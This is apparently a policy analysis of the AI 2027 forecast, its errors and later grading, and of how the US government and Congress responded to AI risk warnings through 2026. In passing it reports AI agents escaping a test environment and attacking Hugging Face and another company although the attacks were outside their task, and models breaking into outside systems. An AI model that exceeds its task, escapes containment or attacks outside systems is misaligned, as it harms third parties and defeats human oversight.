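The doubling time was just as uncertain. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 gave seven months, but the last year alone gave 3.5. In November 2026, the best public models had a 27-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, 2.6 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would get there in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. Over so few doublings, it hardly matters whether they speed up, since making each one 10% faster than the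 last would shorten the 9.5 months only to 8.7.

### Errors in the code and the graph

The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It started with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for each remaining difference between the test and real work. Their write-up included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but according to titotal, the code never used it and the forecasters had entered the date themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" their choice, although Jurkovic's estimate peaked earlier than the entire range the curve gave.

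Both methods also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Running that part of the model backwards implied that AI was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3–30%. The authors traced most of the discrepancy to a bug.

The graph that the authors published with the scenario, and later shared on social media, did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland said he had meant it as a rough illustration, and agreed that it was unrepresentative. This was a serious mistake in a document meant for the public, because people compared new AI models with the graph and thought they were testing the forecast.

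In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group accepted several corrections and disclosed that it had paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. Together with a few fixes of the group's own, these corrections moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. But the group defended publishing the model, arguing that people who ignore such estimates still have to guess. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess how long lawyers will be needed, even if only implicitly.

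That is a fair defence of making a rough model, but not of presenting it as more solid than it was. Lifland seems to have understood this. In April 2025 his own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either of the model's methods gave, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

### Can AI do a century of research in a year?

A separate model covered takeoff, the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The authors estimated that people alone would need about a hundred years to get from one to the other. They then estimated how much each more capable generation of AI would speed up the work, and concluded that takeoff would last about one year.

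The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that this speed-up requires nearly every part of the research to become faster. He was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share u of the work can't be accelerated and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/(u + (1 − u)/s).

If 5% of the work stays at its old speed, the work as a whole can go at most 20 times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. To do a century of work in a year, that share has to be below 1%.

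AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* endorses a reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He pointed out that by the later stages of the scenario, AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task remains that only people can do. He thought the shortage of computing power for experiments was a better objection. AI might get around that shortage by choosing experiments more wisely, since the best employees are perhaps ten times better than typical ones at using the same computers.

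Greenblatt's reply answers Newman's point about human tasks, but the speed of takeoff remains very uncertain. In the formula Ajeya Cotra used, which weights labour and experiments equally, speeding up research a hundredfold with the same computers takes ten thousand times as much labour. Lifland now expects about two years between fully automated coding and superintelligence, with a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more.

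### Why 2027 was the most likely year but not the median

A forecast of when something will happen has a mode, the single most likely year, and a median, the date by which there is a 50% chance it has happened. The two can be far apart when an event might happen soon but might also take decades. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and smaller amounts to every later year, the mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the running total passes 50%.

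The most plausible single story also tends to reach its end too early, because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely, even when at least one of them will probably happen. The authors discussed a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass protests, and supposed for illustration that each had a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors disclosed the difference in a footnote but kept 2027 as the title, partly because changing the date of every event in the story would have taken too much work. They also encouraged people to read 2027 as their forecast. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* column, quotes Kokotajlo predicting AI that is better than humans at everything "by the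 end of 2027 or so". Few readers would have guessed from this that he thought a later date more likely than not. Lifland said in 2026 that the title had led more people to fixate on the year than the authors expected.

### Vance and the early reaction

AI 2027 drew a bigger response than its authors had expected, and the response was mostly friendly. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, recommended the scenario while noting that nobody can see the future.

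Vance brought up AI 2027 in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently hosted Kokotajlo. The blogger Zvi quotes the exchange at length in *AI #117*. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried about AI, particularly about the security of bank accounts and about teenagers growing attached to chatbots. But he expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher pay. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

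*AI 2027* had got Vice President Vance's attention but had not persuaded him of its main claim, that AI would transform everything within a few years. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario failed completely if it was meant to make the White House consider a pause, because its thriller plot about China overwhelms the part about safety. Defenders replied that getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all was a remarkable achievement for one piece of writing. Both sides probably give the scenario too much credit. Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so Vance did not need a story to see it that way, and it was Douthat, not Vance, who raised the idea of a pause.

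### Forecast, fiction or advocacy?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He accepted that the scenario could happen but thought it far more likely that it would not. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he also complained that such stories amount to marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors think human-level AI is close.

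The objection that events are unlikely to follow the exact story is weak, since it applies to any detailed scenario and the authors said so too. The complaint about marketing is stronger, because a warning that a product will soon be powerful enough to take over the world is also a claim that the product will be extremely valuable. Companies can repeat the claim about value and leave out the warning, whatever the authors intended.

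*AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The authors offered bets, paid people to find errors and made dozens of predictions that anyone could later check, steps that only make sense for a forecast. But Lifland said they chose a story because it would feel more urgent than an abstract argument and reach more people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. *AI 2027* was a sincere forecast written in a persuasive form, and many people treated it as advocacy. In 2026 an interviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, spoke of the whole AI community examining its policy ideas, although it officially had none.

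### The longer timelines of late 2025

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts he and Lifland have given over the years for when AI will match top experts at nearly all mental tasks. A selection of these forecasts is below.

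| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Both men still thought such AI might arrive soon. Lifland's estimate had moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, and the four years he then added only returned it to where it had been in mid-2024. Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027.

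Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed" and said Kokotajlo now agreed with him that human-level AI probably would not come this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry because he felt misled. Marcus blamed the scenario for more than it could have caused when he argued that the United States had built its whole national AI policy around the idea that human-level AI was imminent. Vance had told Douthat in May that he expected slow change.

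The press made the revision look bigger than it was. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for the destruction of humanity, and the *Irish Examiner* ran nearly the same headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median, which made a change of two or three years seem much longer. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the new model produced from Lifland's more cautious inputs. The group admitted that the mistake was easy to make, since it had never prominently displayed its old medians.

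*The Limits to Growth* had lost its reputation in a similar way, when critics turned a table of conditional figures into a list of failed predictions. Both works stated the qualification but then used a phrase or a title that encouraged readers to forget it. The critics of *AI 2027*, however, did not wait for the date to pass. Opponents can quote a public update as an admission, but if a forecaster never updates, they have to wait for the deadline.

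### Grading the predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions with actual progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they divided the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. Averaged by category, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, were well behind the forecast. AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best AI model scored 74.5%. METR's time horizon had grown almost exactly as fast as in the actual timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace on the forecast's best-known graph. The authors had published that graph by mistake, and its line did not come from the model, so anyone who judged the forecast by it would have thought the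 forecast less accurate than it was.

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If the whole schedule runs at 65% of that pace, this takes 32 months (21/0.65) and happens at the end of 2027. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which brings the date forward to the summer of 2027.

The authors graded their own forecast, and the score depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February score from 65% to 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the range at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which quantities they included.

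Their worst errors were about people. They had expected the public to become much more concerned about AI than their chosen survey showed, and they had expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. Those parts of the scenario matter most for how governments respond, and the model didn't cover them.

The August update also added methods that don't depend on time horizons. One uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was then 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift would have to reach 20 for AI to replace the engineers. On those guesses, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace the engineers in about May 2028. That date depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated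 an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures too low. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to 2029.

The group shortened its forecast timelines slightly in August. It also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. That condition makes them closer to projections, so if a government does intervene, a missed date will no longer show that the model was wrong.

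### From prediction to recommendation

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action. It describes the United States and China opening their AI research to each other, so that neither has to race for fear of what the other is doing in secret. The authors use a method they call "scenario scrutiny", in which they write out in detail how a policy would work to expose steps that a short proposal could skip.

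Specialist podcasts discussed *Plan A*. Lawfare devoted an episode to examining the proposal with Kokotajlo, and AXRP, introducing its interview with Lifland in August, called it the group's "newest coolest thing". As a recommendation, *Plan A* is less vulnerable than a dated forecast to a year of slow AI progress. But it faces a political objection that a forecast doesn't, because it depends on China's cooperation, which Vance had doubted.

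On September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. In his five-minute talk, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. His 2030 estimate was for a later milestone, AI that matches top experts at everything, so the 2028 date doesn't mean that he had moved that estimate forward by two years.

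The forecast took up one sentence of Kokotajlo's talk. He spent far more time on that summer's incident at Hugging Face, when about a thousand AI agents attacked the company although they knew it was outside their task. He also quoted an OpenAI researcher who admitted that he barely looked at raw code anymore. Neither Kokotajlo's background as a former OpenAI employee nor the incident he described came from a forecasting model. The forecast did make the matter urgent, because he argued that if the same thing happened in a year or two, with far more capable AI, people might not notice until it was too late.

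He asked for more access for outside investigators, because OpenAI had given METR only six days on site and let it examine just one of several incidents. He also wanted companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to around 10%. Both are domestic measures that don't require an agreement with China.

### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took six to 18. The table gives some of Todd's comparisons. FrontierMath is a test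 of very hard mathematics problems with known answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
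| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Almost everyone badly underestimated progress in mathematics, including Todd, who had given a 7% chance of the breakthrough happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

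Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, events take 11–43% longer than in the story, a small error compared with the researchers' 28 years. But he took the 70–90% range from the authors' own grading, so it isn't an independent check. Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress less consistently a year earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, reviewed a survey from the start of 2025. Respondents overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of that year, predicting 88% when the actual figure was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

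Todd attributes his own errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Every forecaster faced this question in early 2025, and he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. In his critique of the model, titotal had argued that forecasters should estimate the long-run trend and distrust the latest burst of progress. The faster trend continued, so people who had followed titotal's advice would have been further from the truth than the model he criticised, although the advice is usually good and most of his other criticisms were correct.

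Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

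## Why has the US national government alternated between concern and dismissal?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI companies to share their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump cancelled the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, then set up a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026. Three months later he called warnings about AI a hoax.

Forecasts had little to do with Trump's changes of position. He repealed Biden's executive order on AI to encourage investment and loosen regulation, and he signed his own after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at breaking into computers. His positions in June and September 2026 conflict less than they seem to, because he accepted that AI could be a cybersecurity threat but never publicly accepted that people might lose control of it. He also thought that slowing down would let China take the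 lead.

### Biden's order of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. That July Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that extrapolating from current systems suggested a serious risk that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system, but Congress did not pass one.

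Biden acted without Congress, issuing an order on October 30 that required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results. No known model had used that much computing power, so the rule depended on a projection that larger models would have more dangerous abilities. This is probably the closest the White House has come to acting on a model-based warning about AI. Fiction also influenced Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

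### The repeal and the "doomer industrial complex"

Trump could cancel the order with a signature because it was not a law. Three days after doing so, he issued a new one that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. David Sacks, an investor and then Trump's chief AI adviser, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear for the same purpose. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

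Vance and Sacks questioned the motives of the people who gave the warnings, which they could do without disputing any particular calculation. Trump had sounded more worried in 2024, when he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was dangerous and that "we have to be very careful with it", though he also wanted to stay ahead of China. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said Trump's interest grew when he saw how much money AI companies could raise. A large carmaker might promise to invest $10 billion, whereas the AI investment Trump announced beside Altman on the day after his inauguration was $500 billion. By the end of 2025 many of his officials believed that AI was producing virtually all of the country's economic growth.

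The administration then tried to limit state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so in December Trump sought a similar result by executive order. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains that, because the order could not override state laws, he told the attorney general to challenge them in court and other officials to withhold federal money, including broadband funds, from states whose laws they considered onerous. In February 2026 the White House also wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose a fellow Republican's AI safety bill, which then died there.

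Supporters of a single national rule mostly argued about costs, and cited a model of their own. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group whose members would benefit from such a rule, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate relied on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is at least as speculative as most forecasts of AI risk.

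### Mythos and the voluntary testing order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, including one that would have let an attacker perfectly imitate a bank's website. Repairs were going slowly. Developers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, according to company figures reproduced in thezvi's *AI #170*.

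Officials could try Anthropic's Mythos model themselves, so they did not have to trust a forecast. The National Security Agency used it to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. Vance held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models. Meanwhile, the administration was defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. According to Platformer, one group of officials was removing Anthropic's products from the government while another was trying to get more agencies access to Mythos.

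Trump was about to sign an order on AI testing in May when Sacks and others persuaded him to postpone it. He signed it in early June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls the signing a victory for White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Under the order, companies may voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The government has classified the details.

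Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the order was a mistake and a step towards compulsory licences. The policy analyst Dave Kasten called it a reasonable compromise but worried about what companies do with models before release. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed.

The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. In June it banned two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to use, so it relied on export controls (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

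Officials issued the order in response to one AI ability, hacking, which already fell within existing agencies' duties and which America's adversaries would also want. They had not said they expected AI systems to escape human control. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, read too much into the order in concluding that the administration had finally seen the point of AI safety.

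### Trump's statements in September 2026

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. By mid-September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest, and several chief executives were calling for a slowdown.

Asked about such warnings, Trump told a reporter that it would be fine because "we'll have a little gear" to stop the machines. On September 10 he said he had no concerns about the pace of AI, only about losing the race. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* also describes a divided administration. A senior industry source told the newspaper that Bessent and the cyber director's office were the most worried about an "unchecked intelligence explosion", but that most of the administration wanted to go faster. The source has an interest in how people see the dispute, though both offices were among those that had pushed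 for the June order.

Trump's tone hardened over the following days. In Ireland he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, but said the country could "put guardrails" on AI. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the danger was a hoax.

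He wrote that no industry had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt it, so the executives' warnings could not be sincere. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, argued nearly the opposite, that Amodei wanted rules because they would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks also thought the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a major cyberattack, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. The ozone treaty partly supports Sacks, since DuPont backed limits on its own product once it could profit from them, though the ozone hole was real regardless of DuPont's motives.

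On September 21 Trump compared AI warnings to climate warnings. According to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he attributed both to "the same people". He wrote that they had claimed global warming would kill everyone within twelve years, and that nobody had died. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report that gives the whole post, traces the twelve years to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which said the world would need to cut emissions by about half by 2030 to have a chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Trump presented this conditional target as a failed prediction and used it to dismiss warnings about AI.

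The next day he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also announced that American documents would stop using the word "artificial", because it made intelligence sound fake. He probably wasn't promising to build AI smarter than any human. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seemed not to know the word had a technical meaning, and he used it as a better name for all AI. But the new name makes the debate harder to follow, since a government that calls every chatbot "super intelligence" can't easily discuss a ban on superintelligence.

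Trump then invited the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to the White House. They promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. On September 29 he signed the order making the new name official, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

In September Trump proposed an "AI Force" that would use criminal law to deal with the harm AI might do. He created it on October 4 as the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but said its purpose was to keep America in the lead. Later that month he promised to ban the term "AI" from official documents. In November, as local opposition to data centres grew, he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down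 the wealth it brought (RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, offers a simpler explanation for Trump's position. He says technology investors paid for Trump's return to office and expected a free hand on AI policy in exchange. The industry did donate heavily, but Trump signed the June order over the objections of Sacks, the industry's closest ally in his circle, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Trump probably cared about investment and economic growth regardless of who paid for his campaign.

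### How each side uses China

In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, arguing that it would let China overtake the United States. He wanted companies to take the lead on safety, and warned that the country would lose the race if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, argued for a federal law because she feared that fifty different sets of state rules would put the country behind China.

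Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader set to become speaker in January 2027, has committed to less. In October he would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one because it would take over part of their work. He and Johnson disagree about regulating American companies. In November, however, both supported using the annual defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

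Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, accepts that a ban on superintelligence would need China's cooperation. He compares the ban to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty is an encouraging sign that enemies can negotiate, but the comparison leaves out the problem of verification. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas verifying that nobody is training a forbidden model would require access to data centres and company records that neither government has offered the other.

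Trump's administration has not always treated talks with China as hopeless. It showed interest in negotiating AI safeguards when he visited Beijing in the spring, after the announcement of Mythos. The press and Sanders's allies expected AI to be a main subject of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, planned for September 24. An agreement with China would be compatible with much of what Trump said that month, provided America kept its lead.

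### The strongest case for speed

The best argument for going fast starts from the premise that advanced AI is dangerous. If Chinese companies are going to build the same systems anyway, an American pause will only affect who has them first. Researchers at Neo Research judged in mid-2026 that the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was about three to six months behind the Western frontier. A one-year pause could therefore erase that lead.

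Mythos is good evidence for this view. An American company built it first, so American companies and agencies could look for holes in their own software before a hostile government had a comparable tool. If a hostile government had built it first, they might have learned about those 10,000 vulnerabilities from the attacks. Delay also harms people. After the November elections, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked a congresswoman to reconsider her call for a pause, because AI-assisted research might save him.

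Supporters of fast AI development can also argue that the government can act without new laws. It used existing powers to stop two Anthropic models in June, and companies that fear their own products are free to slow down.

These arguments make a strong case against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against audits or incident reports, which should delay a company by far less than six months. The claim that regulation protects big companies is also weak here, because the main federal proposal places its heaviest duties on developers earning more than $500 million a year.

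The argument also depends on how bad it would be to lose to China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if America builds superintelligence at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if it builds more slowly, the chance is 5%. Suppose also that at full speed America has a 90% chance of beating China. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as a 15% chance of catastrophe, slowing down is worthwhile as long as China's chance of winning stays below 55%. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as a 50% chance of catastrophe, the limit falls to 20%. Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", leaves out the possibility that the winning country could lose control of its AI.

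The administration's chip policy fits the slogan badly. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which have about six times the processing power of the best chips it could previously sell there, in return for a 25% fee. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Officials argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. But selling China the means to catch up is hard to defend if a lead of a few months decides everything.

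### The Obernolte–Trahan proposal

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Such harm could come through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or the model's own unsupervised actions. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and let independent auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

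In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though they could still have regulated its use. Transformer called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet, but it had little support in Washington. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed any limit on the states. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections, and some senior Republicans thought the limits on states were too narrow.

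The full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

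The sponsors had always offered industry a single national standard in return for federal oversight, but the elections changed that bargain. On November 19 Trahan outlined a new version in which federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, which removes most of what industry stood to gain. She also wants companies to report and submit to audits when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. At the start of December she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

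### The ban on superintelligence

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and stop work on advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and staff in place. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
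|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main rule | Publish safety plans, report incidents, accept audits | No training, changes or new releases during the pause, then federal approval before release |
| Superintelligence | No ban | Permanent ban |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
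| Main opponents | Critics of limits on state laws, some Republicans | Trump, Republican leaders, critics worried about China |

Most outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, above the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, so the pause would affect far more than a few experimental systems. It also has no end date, and its length would depend on how quickly a president appointed officials and they wrote rules, either of which could take years.

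Defining superintelligence in law is difficult too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which arguably described models already on sale. By September 23 the sponsors' definition covered AI that exceeds people in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

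Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has support from some AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Its chances in the Republican Congress were poor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the elections, the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari urged her party to make the bill a priority from the first day of the new Congress. In November, the House and Senate versions were still with the committees that had received them in September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

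### Incidents and the next Congress

Sanders's office justified the ban mainly with incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems. Ten House members from both parties cited similar cases in September when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. Neither Sanders's office nor the House members relied much on forecasts with specific dates, although the idea of superintelligence comes from projections about where AI is heading.

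The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest case of an incident prompting a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

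By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's main provisions were already in the June draft, before the attack, so the attack may have raised interest in the bill but can't explain its contents.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to push for AI safety laws but considers the result uncertain because government is divided. Trump can veto any bill, and if every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

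## How have US states, Britain, the EU and China responded to the same warnings?

The White House changed course, but other governments with much the same evidence passed laws or set up bodies to test AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union can fine companies that fail to reduce such risks. Britain mostly tests models. China is planning for a possible loss of control over AI while rejecting American calls to slow down.

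These governments disagree less about the danger than about what to do. All of them mention catastrophic harm or loss of control in official documents, but none has made companies slow down. The measures that passed mostly put little burden on companies. In the clearest example, California's governor vetoed a burdensome bill in 2024 and signed a less burdensome one a year later.

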